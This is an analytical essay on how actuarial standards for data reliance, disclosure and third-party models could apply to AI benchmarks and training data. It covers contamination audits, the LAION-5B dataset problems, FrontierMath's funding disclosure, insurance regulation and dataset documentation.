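The method also didn't work reliably on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as chat assistants instead of continuing the text, so Lau and colleagues call those audits unreliable. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, data that was very probably in their training sets scored about the same as new material from 2026. The method becomes less sensitive as models improve, because a model that already predicts nearly every word correctly has few mistakes left for the extra documents to fix.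 It is useful for open models, but an outsider still can't show that a leading commercial model is free of contamination.

### Keeping questions out of training data

The easiest precaution is a *canary string*, a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files. Since the code should appear nowhere else, developers can search for it and delete any document that contains it. But the search misses copies of a question that lack the code, such as one posted on a forum without it or paraphrased by a model. The precaution also works only if developers run the search. OpenAI recommends that developers strictly filter out documents containing canary strings, and that benchmark makers consider password protection.

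Private test sets give stronger protection. In OpenAI's GDPval, specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, which OpenAI admits takes a lot of resources. Secrecy prevents the kind of public audits that exposed the errors in SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, so a private benchmark may contain many wrong answers even if its questions never leak. When an evaluator tests a commercial model over the internet, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep them for training.

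A higher score on public tasks than on private ones can suggest contamination, but only if the two sets are equally hard. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of a private set taken from commercial software. It also says the private tasks are harder, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from leaks.

Evaluators can also keep writing new questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recent material. A model can't have been trained on questions written after its training ended. But the work never ends, and each new edition needs enough questions to separate the models. Scores on different editions also aren't directly comparable, and questions go stale quickly. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE as a strong contender to replace the SWE-bench family, but by October 2026 the altered tasks in MaxxBench had already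 raised doubts about DeepSWE.

### Correcting a score for leaked questions

A professional standard should require the developer to check for contamination. The hospital that is considering an AI assistant can read MedQA's questions, but it cannot find out whether they were in the model's training data. The developer can search those data at modest cost. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end chips to prepare 260 gigabytes of text for a search by meaning. Preparing all of Olmo 3's pre-training data might take up to a hundred times as much computing, but a company that trains large models could still afford that.

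A developer that has the training data can also test whether leaks explain a result. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this for a method of selecting training text. It first recalculated the scores without the test questions that overlapped with the training data, then removed the overlapping 0.13% of the training data and retrained small models from scratch. A developer can recalculate scores at almost no cost, though retraining a leading model would be far too expensive.

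There is more than one way to do the recalculation. Qin and colleagues propose an *Anti-Hack score*, which marks every leaked question wrong and leaves the total number of questions unchanged. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first place among the four models to last. An obvious alternative is to remove the leaked questions and score the model on the rest. A rough calculation from the published leak rates and scores gives a very different result:

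| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions removed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 80 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 78 |

Removing the leaked questions leaves ERNIE in first place. The reversal occurs only if we assume it would have got every leaked question wrong. That assumption is too harsh, because ERNIE solved about 87% of the GSM8K problems it didn't recite and would surely have solved many of the others without help.

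But removing the leaked questions still leaves scores too high. Some of the remaining questions were probably in the training data, since the strict matching rule misses anything the model recites imperfectly. For example, HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, but the solutions didn't match, so only 6.1% count as leaked. The MuSR experiment also suggests that seeing some questions can improve a model's results on the rest.

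The Anti-Hack averages have a smaller flaw too. The WinoGrande benchmark consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that sees one can write the other without having trained on it. Qin and colleagues say that such a match is not evidence of a leak, but they still mark the answer wrong. This lowers each model's average by about half a point and doesn't change the models' ranking.

An actuary facing a similar problem would look for a realistic estimate. Suppose 4,000 of the 40,000 motor claims might be duplicates. Deleting them all would probably make the price too low, and keeping them all would probably make it too high. The actuary could check a sample to see how many are real, or widen the range of results. The Anti-Hack score corresponds to deleting every doubtful claim, so it is useful as a low estimate but not as a measure of the model's true ability.

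The data allow a better estimate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE scored 59% overall, solving about 76% of the 155 questions it could recite and 50% of the other 293. The DeepSeek and Xiaomi models each scored 51% on the whole test, and neither recited any question together with its answer options. An estimate of around 50% for ERNIE therefore seems reasonable, provided the developer explains that the leaked questions might have been easier and that others may have leaked undetected.

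Removing the problems that ERNIE recited doesn't work for HumanEval, because only six problems remain. ERNIE solved all six, but an actuary would say that six records are too few for the analysis. The developer should leave HumanEval out of its results and explain why.

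## Relying on data that others supply

Baidu could have searched its own training data for copies of GSM8K before it released ERNIE. A company that builds a mathematics tutor on ERNIE can't run that search, because it has the model but not the data. Actuaries also rely on data from other people for most of their assignments, and section 3.5 of ASOP 23 sets out what the actuary and the supplier are each responsible for.

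### The actuary and the supplier

Under section 3.5, the people who supply data are responsible for its accuracy and completeness. The actuary may rely on the data, but still has to follow the sections on reviewing it and deciding whether it is good enough to use. The actuary should also disclose the extent of the reliance when it is relevant and material. In ASOP 41, the Actuarial Standards Board explains that relying on a source means using it "without assuming responsibility" for it.

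Suppose the motor insurer's claims department left 2,000 claims out of the file, and nothing in the file showed they were missing. The department is responsible for the omission. The actuary is responsible for reviewing the file properly, deciding to use it and doing the calculation that follows. The actuary, not the department, would therefore be responsible for overlooking the 600 payments dated before their accidents.

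Section 3.6 covers other information that an actuary needs to interpret the data, such as contracts. Suppose an insurer stopped covering taxis in 2024, according to its policy document, but the file contains 300 taxi accidents from 2025. Either the document or the file could be wrong. The actuary has to use professional judgement to decide whether to use each of them, and should consider disclosing a decision to leave out relevant information.

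Coggins wrote *Reliance and the ASOPs* (2017) while she chaired the Actuarial Standards Board. She stresses that reliance "is not intended to be passive". The standards allow actuaries to rely on others in good faith, and in her view an actuary earns that protection by first assessing the data and then disclosing the reliance. An actuary who doesn't disclose it takes on responsibility for the supplier's part too.

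James Gutterman, writing as a member of the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, which deals with complaints against US actuaries, gives an example of what this assessment might involve. An actuary has to certify that an insurer's price increases for 500 small employers complied with state law, and an underwriter supplies a list of the increases. The actuary looks for outliers, compares the average increase in each quarter with the insurer's official price changes, and checks a small sample against the original files. In the certificate, the actuary names the underwriter as the source and describes the tests. Gutterman warns that actuaries can't avoid responsibility just by saying they relied on somebody else.

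### Four statements about somebody else's assumption

Actuaries also use assumptions that other people chose. For example, an insurer's finance director may assume repair costs will rise by 3% next year. Under the current ASOP 41, an actuary who finds this assumption reasonable doesn't have to comment on it. A reader who sees no comment can't tell whether the actuary examined the figure closely or barely thought about it.

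The Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2024) would require an actuary who disclaims responsibility for an important assumption or method to identify it, name who set it, explain why that party set it, and disclose how far the actuary had reviewed it. The actuary would also have to make one of four statements. The last column below gives invented examples of what a company might write about data from an AI supplier.

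| The actuary's statement | What the actuary must add | A possible equivalent for AI data |
|---|---|---|
| The actuary reviewed the assumption and found it reasonable and consistent with the assignment | Nothing | "We relabelled a random sample and found few errors." |
| The assumption does not significantly conflict with what the actuary would consider reasonable | Nothing | "The supplier's account of its filters seems sensible for our purpose." |
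| The assumption does significantly conflict with it | How it conflicts, why the actuary still used it, and whether intended users can rely on the results | "A quarter of the answer key is wrong, but our customer requires this score." |
| The actuary could not judge the assumption | Why not, and whether intended users can rely on the results | "The supplier will not show us its training data." |

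Gutterman gives an extreme example of a conflict, in which a city's pension board orders its actuary to use the Northampton Table, an eighteenth-century table of death rates. People now live much longer, so the table makes the pensions look far cheaper than they are. An actuary who accepts the job should say prominently that the table is unreasonable, so that a local journalist can see why the city's reported pension debt has halved.

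The two favourable statements are hard to tell apart. In its comments on the third draft, the life insurance council of the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) asks the Board either to combine them or to make clear that both require a review. The council also points out that when the law prescribes an assumption, the actuary doesn't have to warn readers that it is unreasonable, even if the official tables are decades out of date. A similar gap in an AI standard would matter if a government required developers to report scores on a flawed benchmark.

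The four statements apply to assumptions and methods. For data, the draft refers actuaries back to ASOP 23, which calls for disclosing the extent of reliance but has no such list. Extending the list to data would be worthwhile for AI. A company that writes "We used public data from a third party" discloses its reliance but not whether anyone judged the data. If it had to choose one of the four statements, it would have to disclose that too.

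### Models that the actuary did not build

Actuaries have had to use other professions' models for decades. In the late 1990s the Actuarial Standards Board began work on a modelling standard, mainly because actuaries who priced insurance against earthquakes and hurricanes depended on specialised models that other professionals had developed. Its *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, adopted in December 2019, now covers models in every area of actuarial work.

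Under ASOP 56, an actuary who can't get much information about a model, or can't fully understand how it works, should disclose how far they rely on it. They should also make a reasonable attempt to learn what its developer built it for, how it works in general, what its results are most sensitive to, and what its main strengths and limitations are. The actuary may rely on experts, and can consider whether other experts have tested the model or disagree about it.

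The actuary should still make practical efforts to follow the rest of ASOP 56, including its section on checking a model's output. The actuary can compare the output with past results, with data the developer held back from the model, or with a different model's output. None of these checks requires access to the training data, so the hospital could use them on its diagnostic assistant even if the seller says nothing about how the assistant was trained.

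ASOP 56 defines data more widely than ASOP 23 does. Its definition covers "facts or information" that go into a model or help someone choose what goes in, including the output of other models, so web pages and synthetic patient notes would probably count. But for selecting or reviewing a model's data, ASOP 56 refers actuaries to ASOP 23, where the narrower definition applies. Anyone adapting the two standards for AI should use the wider definition in both.

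The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) gives more specific advice, although it is educational and sets no requirements. It recommends test data that represent the people and situations the system will meet. One way to get such data is to divide the population into groups and sample from each in proportion. It also recommends testing unusual cases, because a model may have had few similar examples to learn from. It warns that testing a large language model may take more data than actuaries can easily produce, in which case they could look for additional datasets. Those datasets would often come from another supplier, whose work the actuaries would need to check.

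### From a web page to a hospital ward

Several organizations might contribute to the hospital's assistant before the hospital buys it. A non-profit group copies billions of web pages. A second group filters them into a dataset, and an AI developer trains a base model on it. A contractor hires people to label medical notes, and a smaller company uses those labels to turn the base model into a diagnostic assistant. At each handover, the recipient can check some of what it receives but has to trust the supplier for the rest.

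| Handover | What the recipient can check | What the recipient usually takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl to dataset curator | The content, language and address of each page | Who wrote the page and whether they agreed to this use |
| Curator to base model developer | Samples, duplicates, and matches with benchmarks or known harmful files | What the curator removed, and why |
| Labelling contractor to product company | Whether independent experts give the same labels | Who did the labelling, and whether they used an AI model |
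| Base model developer to product company | How the model behaves on the company's own tests | Almost everything about the pre-training data |
| Product company to hospital | How often the assistant is right on past cases | Both companies' data, and whether an update will change the assistant |

Labels are among the easier things to check. The International Actuarial Association recommends giving labellers clear instructions, having several people label the same items independently, and involving experts when the material is medical or legal. Suppose the contractor delivers 100,000 labelled notes and promises that no more than 2% of the labels are wrong. The product company asks doctors to relabel a random sample of 400 and finds 20 errors, or 5%. The true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%, so the contractor has very likely broken its promise. The company can send the notes back before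 training a model on them.

The hospital can't repeat this check because it never sees the labels. It could notice that the assistant often misses a certain disease, but it couldn't tell whether bad labels, the base model or something else caused the problem.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows what can go wrong when a widely used dataset has a defect that most recipients don't look for. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in March 2022. It contained the web addresses of 5.85 billion images, each paired with the text that accompanied the image. LAION took the pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used a model to keep those in which the text seemed to match the image. LAION described the dataset as uncurated, recommended it for research and advised against using it for finished commercial products.

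Developers used LAION-5B for commercial products anyway. The best-known example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose first versions were trained on parts of the dataset. Many other companies and hobbyists then built on Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries in LAION-5B were suspected links to child sexual abuse material. Child protection organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel could not download the images to check them himself, since possessing them is a crime, so he relied largely on services that compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.

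An ordinary review would almost certainly have missed these links. About one entry in 1.8 million was suspected, so a developer who checked 100,000 random images would have had about a 5% chance of finding at least one. Fingerprint matching can check a whole collection. It requires the downloaded images and the cooperation of the organisations that hold the fingerprints, but a company with the resources to train an image generator could have arranged both.

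LAION withdrew the dataset when the findings came out. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations, including the 1,008 in Thiel's report. LAION called this an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse images, because many no longer worked. But the lists covered only material that those organisations already knew about, so links to other abuse images could remain.

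Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had trained its models on a filtered part of the dataset. Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, but by then people had made many copies of it. Google's researchers had been more careful with LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of the dataset that they used to train the image generator Imagen. They reported in 2022 that an audit had found pornography and racist slurs, and gave their reliance on such data as one reason not to release Imagen.

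Anyone who still had the original list could delete the links missing from the new one. Nobody could correct a finished model this way, because it doesn't store its training images as separate files. The developers who trained on LAION-5B therefore had their last good opportunity to deal with the problem easily before training.

### Licences that get lost

A dataset's licence is legally separate from its accuracy, but developers still need to know whether they are allowed to use the data. In actuarial terms, a licence label is more like the contracts in section 3.6 than like the data themselves, so the recipient may rely on the label unless a problem becomes apparent.

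The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI datasets, found that licence labels are often missing or wrong. Its first large audit, published in 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, and the error rate was above 50%. The researchers reduced the share with no known licence to around 30% by checking the original sources, which showed that much of the missing information still existed but had not been passed on with the data.

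A correct licence label can also mislead. In a later audit, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, the group examined nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. For instance, a curator might publish a collection of captions under a licence that permits any use, although the website they came from forbids commercial use. A company that reads only the curator's licence would miss that restriction.

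A recipient who finds a mismatch like this should stop and decide whether to use the data, by the reasoning of section 3.6. But the recipient will notice the mismatch only if the earlier terms are still attached to the data. Each supplier should therefore pass on the terms it received as well as its own.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

A recipient may also need to know about the supplier's relationships. Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 and presented its mathematics problems as unpublished. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

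More details followed in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, and it had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI was preparing 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 announcement, so some mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the lack of openness a mistake and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

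There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. But OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap doesn't show that o3 was trained on the answers. Even so, readers in December had good reason to want this information, because OpenAI had announced a record on a test that it had paid for and could read most of.

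Under section 3.4.2 of ASOP 41, an actuary who is not financially or organisationally independent should disclose any relevant information that isn't apparent. This would cover an actuary in Epoch AI's position. The Actuarial Standards Board states in its 2024 draft that nothing in the revised standard requires an actuary to disclose confidential information, which seems to let an actuary bound by a secrecy clause withhold this information. However, the profession's code of conduct separately requires actuaries to disclose their sources of payment. An actuary would be wise to refuse a secrecy clause before starting the work.

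People at a large company may not know about all of its relationships. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026) raises the concern that an actuary at a global firm may not know of a conflict in another country's office, and proposes limiting the duty to what the actuary knows or could reasonably find out. Similarly, the people at an AI company who report a benchmark score may not know that a colleague has bought access to the answers. They could find out by asking, and should do so when they didn't build the benchmark themselves.

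### Regulators and the vendors behind insurers

Section 3.5 of ASOP 23 makes suppliers responsible for their data, but the Board has authority only over actuaries, so it can't make a software company answer questions or correct a file. US insurance regulators have been trying to deal with a similar problem. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose 56 members come from every state, the District of Columbia and five territories.

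Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote a first draft of new rules on outside data and models, according to minutes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2025). The NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) would give regulators access to the outside data and models that insurers use in decisions that directly affect consumers, such as pricing, claims and fraud detection. Vendors would have to register, confirm their compliance every year and report important changes, according to a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields, *NAIC’s Third-Party Data and Model Vendors Regulatory Framework Strikes Some Sour Notes*. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the regulators were considering industry comments that could narrow the registration rules.

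A July draft from the NAIC (2026) focuses on pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) in property and casualty insurance, which includes motor policies. Under the draft, vendors would disclose how they manage their data and models and which insurers had bought them, and would commit to answering regulators' questions within set times. They would also document each model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations and performance. Under ASOP 56, an actuary should already try to learn much the same about someone else's model, but the draft would require the vendor to supply the information.

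Insurers would still be responsible for the data and models they got from a registered vendor. When the regulators discussed their plans in October 2025, they made it a principle that insurers remain ultimately responsible for the results of outside data and models, according to NOLHGA (2025), the national organisation of life and health insurance guaranty associations. The law firm Alston & Bird also notes that the registry is not meant to replace insurers' own checks on their vendors.

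The rules may cover only companies that deal directly with an insurer, though. The working definition from October describes a third party as an organisation that "engages with an insurer" to provide data, models or their output. A company that sells an insurer a pricing tool clearly qualifies. If the company built the tool on another developer's language model, that developer might not qualify, because it may never have dealt with the insurer. The regulators could ask the company about the language model's training data, but the company probably wouldn't know.

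The NAIC is also testing a set of questions for examining insurers' use of AI, including the sources and types of data behind each system. Carlton Fields' *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup* reports that trade groups complained before the trial about "the lack of detail and guidance". The regulators went ahead and later widened the trial, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. By August 2026, AI governance was moving "from the policy manual into the examination file", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). Insurers that expect examiners to ask where a vendor's data came from therefore have a practical reason to ask the vendor first.

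### Can everyone disclaim responsibility?

One objection to reliance rules is that a series of honest disclaimers may leave nobody responsible. In a hypothetical case, a curator warns that its dataset is unfiltered. The base model's developer discloses that it relied on public datasets, and the product company discloses that it relied on the base model. The seller tells doctors in its contract to verify every diagnosis, and the doctors assume that somebody tested the product. Nobody has checked the data, even though all the disclosures are true.

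Defenders can reply that each disclaimer at least shows where the checking stopped. The hospital in this example would know that nobody had vouched for the pre-training data, and could run its own tests or buy something else. Without the disclaimers, it might assume that a large, respected company had checked the data.

The FrontierMath case supports the defenders. The problem was a missing disclosure, and once readers knew about OpenAI's access, they could give less weight to the December score and more to problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen. The LAION-5B case mostly supports the critics. LAION warned people about its dataset from the start, but many people trained commercial models on it without running the checks that the warning called for. The children in those images could not have protected themselves by reading a warning and choosing something else.

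Disclaimers cause less trouble in actuarial work for two reasons. The supplier is often the actuary's own client, who can answer questions about the data and will lose money if the price is wrong. Also, an actuary who says nothing about an assumption is presumed to have taken responsibility for it. No such presumption applies when an AI company publishes a score and says nothing about the data.

An AI standard should therefore include the same presumption. Whoever makes a claim about a model should be responsible for all the data behind the claim, except the parts they specifically disclaim. Disclaiming data should also limit what they can claim. If a seller can't judge whether its base model trained on MedQA, it should either test the assistant on fresh questions or stop advertising its MedQA score. The seller could still rely on other people's data, but could no longer make a confident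 claim based on data that nobody had checked.

This would not work for every defect. Fresh questions can reveal an inflated score, but the hospital could never have found abuse images in a training set through its tests. For harms like that, the duty to check has to fall on the first company that can. For LAION-5B, it would have fallen on the curator and then on the developers who downloaded the images, regardless of their suppliers' disclaimers.

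Several parties can share responsibility without leaving gaps if they divide it explicitly. The pension committees describe a report on retired workers' medical benefits in which a health actuary is responsible for the medical costs and a pension actuary for the rest. The hospital could ask its seller for a similar breakdown, listing separately who checked the pre-training data, the labels and the test questions, and how. If the entry for the pre-training data is blank, the hospital can ask about it before signing the contract.

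## What dataset documentation records and what an actuary must disclose

If the hospital asks who checked the data behind its diagnostic assistant, the seller may send a *datasheet*, a structured description of a dataset, usually written by the people who made it. AI researchers have proposed several documents of this kind since 2018. Actuaries instead write about data after using it, in the report that gives the client the result.

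### What the actuary has to disclose

Section 4.1 of ASOP 23 lists eleven disclosures. The Actuarial Standards Board expects each one only "when relevant and material", which leaves a lot to the actuary's judgement. In plain words, the report should give:

- the sources of the data
- any limits on how people can use the work because the quality of the data is uncertain
- whether the actuary reviewed the data and, if not, why not and how that limits the work
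- unresolved doubts about values that could significantly affect the result
- significant steps the actuary took to repair the data
- significant adjustments or assumptions that made the analysis possible, including any that the actuary knows somebody else applied to the data
- any high uncertainty or significant bias that the data may have put into the result, with its nature and possible size if the actuary can reasonably work them out
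- how far the actuary relied on data and information from other people
- any important assumption or method that the law prescribed
- any important assumption or method for which the actuary disclaims responsibility
- any significant departure from ASOP 23.

The motor insurer's actuary might disclose most of this in one paragraph. The claims department supplied 40,000 claims, which the actuary reviewed but did not audit. In 600 rows, the payment date came before the accident date. The department corrected 520 of these from its records, and the actuary left out the other 80. If all 80 were genuine claims of average size, the total cost would be about 0.2% higher.

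Given the last sentence, the insurer can probably ignore the problem. But if the 80 rows included several serious injuries, the effect could be much larger, and the insurer might want to search the paper files before setting a price.

An actuary's report can refer to disclosures in another document, such as an annual valuation, instead of repeating them, provided the intended users can get that document.

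### Enough detail for another actuary to judge

The Actuarial Standards Board's *ASOP No. 41, Actuarial Communications* (2010) adds the general test of whether another actuary qualified in the same field could use the report to make "an objective appraisal of the reasonableness" of the work. An article from the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline recommends this test as a good summary of what actuaries need to disclose.

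The other actuary doesn't need to be able to repeat the calculation, so the report can leave out the claims file. But it should show, for example, that the insurer's own figures for electric cars and the industry figures each got half the weight. The other actuary could then argue that the industry figures deserved less weight. Kent (2026), commenting for the American Academy of Actuaries' casualty council, writes that "reasonableness is in the eye of the beholder" and so asks for practical guidance on the test.

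Many benchmark scores would fail a similar test. An evaluator from another company can't judge a score of 93% without knowing how the laboratory prompted the model and graded its answers.

ASOP 41 also covers information that arrives late. An actuary's report should state its *information date*, the date up to which the actuary considered data. Suppose a laboratory finishes its tests on 1 March, learns on 10 March that fifty reference answers are wrong, and plans to publish on 15 March. An actuary in this position who had no time to revise the report should disclose the problem in it. If a later report gives a significantly different result, the actuary should say that the earlier one is no longer valid and explain the change. Under such a rule, a laboratory that corrected its answer key and got a significantly different score couldn't replace the old score without explaining why.

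An actuary who departs from a standard should disclose the departure, the reason for it and its effect. Under the same rule, a laboratory that skipped a contamination check would have to give its reason and consider how much higher the score might be as a result.

The 2010 version of ASOP 41 still appears to be in force. The Actuarial Standards Board approved a third draft of its replacement in December 2025 and took comments from 2 March to 1 June 2026. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026), the draft followed 28 comment letters on the previous one and expands the discussion of disclosures. There is no sign that the Board has adopted it, but the Board had meetings scheduled for 21–23 September and 2–4 December, so a decision may be close or not yet public. New standards normally take effect four months after adoption,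 and Kent asks for longer this time because some actuaries start preparing their documents more than four months ahead.

### Forms for describing AI datasets

Bender and Friedman proposed *data statements* in 2018 for datasets of written or spoken language. Each one records why the makers chose the texts, which varieties of a language they contain, who the speakers were, and who labeled the data (the *annotators*). The aim is to tell users whose language the data contains, because a system trained on one group's language may work badly for another.

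*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, first appeared in the same year and is named after the sheets that come with electronic components. It has about fifty questions on why a dataset was made and how it is collected, cleaned, labelled, distributed and maintained. Some concern known errors and tasks for which people should not use the data.

The *Dataset Nutrition Label*, also from 2018, is a short summary modelled on food labels. Its second version includes warnings about particular uses of the data. *Data Cards*, which researchers at Google published in 2022, arrange information in layers, so that a manager can read a summary and an engineer can look up the details. They also have space for the makers to explain their decisions.

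MLCommons, an industry and academic group, released *Croissant*, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, in 2024. A Croissant file lists a dataset's licence, its files and the fields in each file, so a program can load the data without a person first working out how they are arranged. An extension adds fields for collection methods, labelling, biases and limitations. Software can generate the basic description, but someone who knows the dataset has to fill in the extension.

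NIST also began a pilot project in 2025 whose topics include documentation of datasets and models. NIST writes preliminary texts called *zero drafts* and passes them to standards bodies to develop.

All of these describe data, or data and models, whereas *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), written at Meta, describes the evaluation. Its form has 27 questions, some mandatory, in five groups: who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is. The form also records the evaluation's purpose. An evaluation that helps engineers improve a model should be quick and detailed, while one that helps a hospital choose a product should resemble the hospital's work. Documents for several models can refer to the same factsheet, so nobody has to describe a popular benchmark again for each new model.

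Bordes and colleagues include three completed examples, one of which contains an error. Their card for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists 80 questions but describes the design as a "continuous arena with periodic updates". That description fits Chatbot Arena, a separate project by MT-Bench's creators in which members of the public compare models. A reader who trusted the card might think that MT-Bench gets new questions regularly and worry less about contamination.

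### The documents side by side

| The actuary's disclosure | Closest entry in AI documentation | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the data | Origin and collection, in most of the forms | Whether the current user checked this account |
| Limits on using the work | Unsuitable uses, in datasheets and Eval Factsheets | Whether the current use is suitable |
| Whether the actuary reviewed the data | Quality checks by the dataset's makers | Whether the current user checked anything |
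| Unresolved doubts | Known errors, in datasheets | Whether the errors could change this result |
| Repairs | Cleaning and labelling, in datasheets | What later users repaired |
| Adjustments to data or results | Grading procedure, in Eval Factsheets | Whether an evaluator left out questions or changed the grading for this score |
| Bias in the result, and its size | Known biases in the dataset | How far this score is too high or too low |
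| Extent of reliance | Names of sources and contributors | Who takes responsibility for their accuracy |
| Departures from the standard | Usually a blank answer | Why it is blank, and whether that matters |
| Enough detail for another actuary to appraise the work | Enough detail to repeat the evaluation, an aim of Eval Factsheets | Whether the conclusion was reasonable |

AI documents describe how people made the data, but they can also include the kind of judgement an actuary makes about whether the data suit a use. The sample factsheet for ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, estimates that 5% of the labels are wrong and warns against using ImageNet to evaluate medical imaging or fairness. These judgements are more specific than many actuarial disclosures.

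However, the card doesn't show how the errors affect a score. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so a 5% error rate would mean about 2,500 wrong labels. They hardly matter if one model scores 60% and another 90%. But if the scores are 91% and 92%, the models differ by only 500 images, and the wrong labels could easily decide which one comes first. The people who wrote the card couldn't have worked this out in advance for every pair of models someone might compare.

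Datasheets and actuarial disclosures differ mainly in who writes them and when. A dataset's makers usually write a datasheet before they know how most people will use the data, while an actuary writes a disclosure about one result after using the data. In ASOP 23's terms, a datasheet is information from a supplier, which the actuary can use to decide how far to rely on the data.

AI developers need both dataset documentation and the kind of disclosure required of actuaries. The hospital's seller would struggle to find out where MedQA's questions came from without a datasheet, but would also have to justify its own claim about diagnosis, which no datasheet can do for it.

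### How often developers fill in the forms

Hugging Face also hosts datasets, which users can document with a *dataset card*, a web page whose suggested sections are based partly on datasheets. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found that 7,433 of about 24,000 public datasets, or 31%, had a card. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 8% of those that nobody had downloaded.

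The cards contained little about whether the data suit a particular use. About 70% of the text described the dataset and its structure. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, biases and limitations, made up 2%. Length is a crude measure, since one sentence about a serious flaw can be more useful than a page about file formats, but 2% leaves very little room for the disclosures in the middle rows of the table.

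A related study by Liang and colleagues covered 32,111 *model cards*, which describe trained models. The training section was filled in on about 74% of the cards, but the limitations section on only 17% and the evaluation section on 15%. Both studies are a few years old, and many of the uploads were probably student projects or experiments that never needed full documentation. The studies also checked only whether sections were filled in, not whether the contents were true.

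### Low agreement in a well-documented dataset

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (August 2026), Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru audited 21 resources for training or testing how models handle harmful content, such as hate speech. They divided these into 25 *slices*, each covering one language in one resource: seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French. They then compared the resources' descriptions with the tables in the resources' papers and, where possible, with the released files.

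One of the best-documented datasets was XTREMESPEECH, from *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), by Maronikolakis and colleagues. It comes with a full data statement. Local fact-checkers in four countries collected hostile passages and labelled each one as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. To check the labels, the researchers showed passages from one annotator to another and calculated Cohen's kappa, or κ, which measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance:

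κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two annotators each label 70% of passages derogatory, 20% exclusionary and 10% dangerous. If they chose at random in these proportions, they would agree on 54% of the passages (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 60%, κ is (0.60 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.13.

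That is the figure for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, the lowest in the audit. For all four countries together, κ was 0.23. The proportions in the example are invented, but they show why a low κ matters to anyone testing a model. If the first annotator's labels are the answer key, the second annotator, a trained local fact-checker, scores 60%, while a program that calls every passage derogatory scores 70%.

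Maronikolakis and colleagues published the Kenyan figure and discussed it, and Onuoha and colleagues praise their openness. Maronikolakis and colleagues also point out that their task is unusually hard, because every passage is extreme and annotators have to decide how extreme. But a developer who reads only the description of the whole collection could miss its weakest part. They could also easily overestimate how much Swahili there is, since only about 8% of the Kenyan slice is purely in Swahili.

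The data may still suit other purposes. Annotators agreed much better on whom a passage attacked, with a κ of 0.69 across the collection. A developer could reasonably use those labels to study which groups people target, without claiming that a model can grade how dangerous a Kenyan post is. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the three categories don't match distinctions that Kenyan annotators make, in which case hiring more annotators would not help much.

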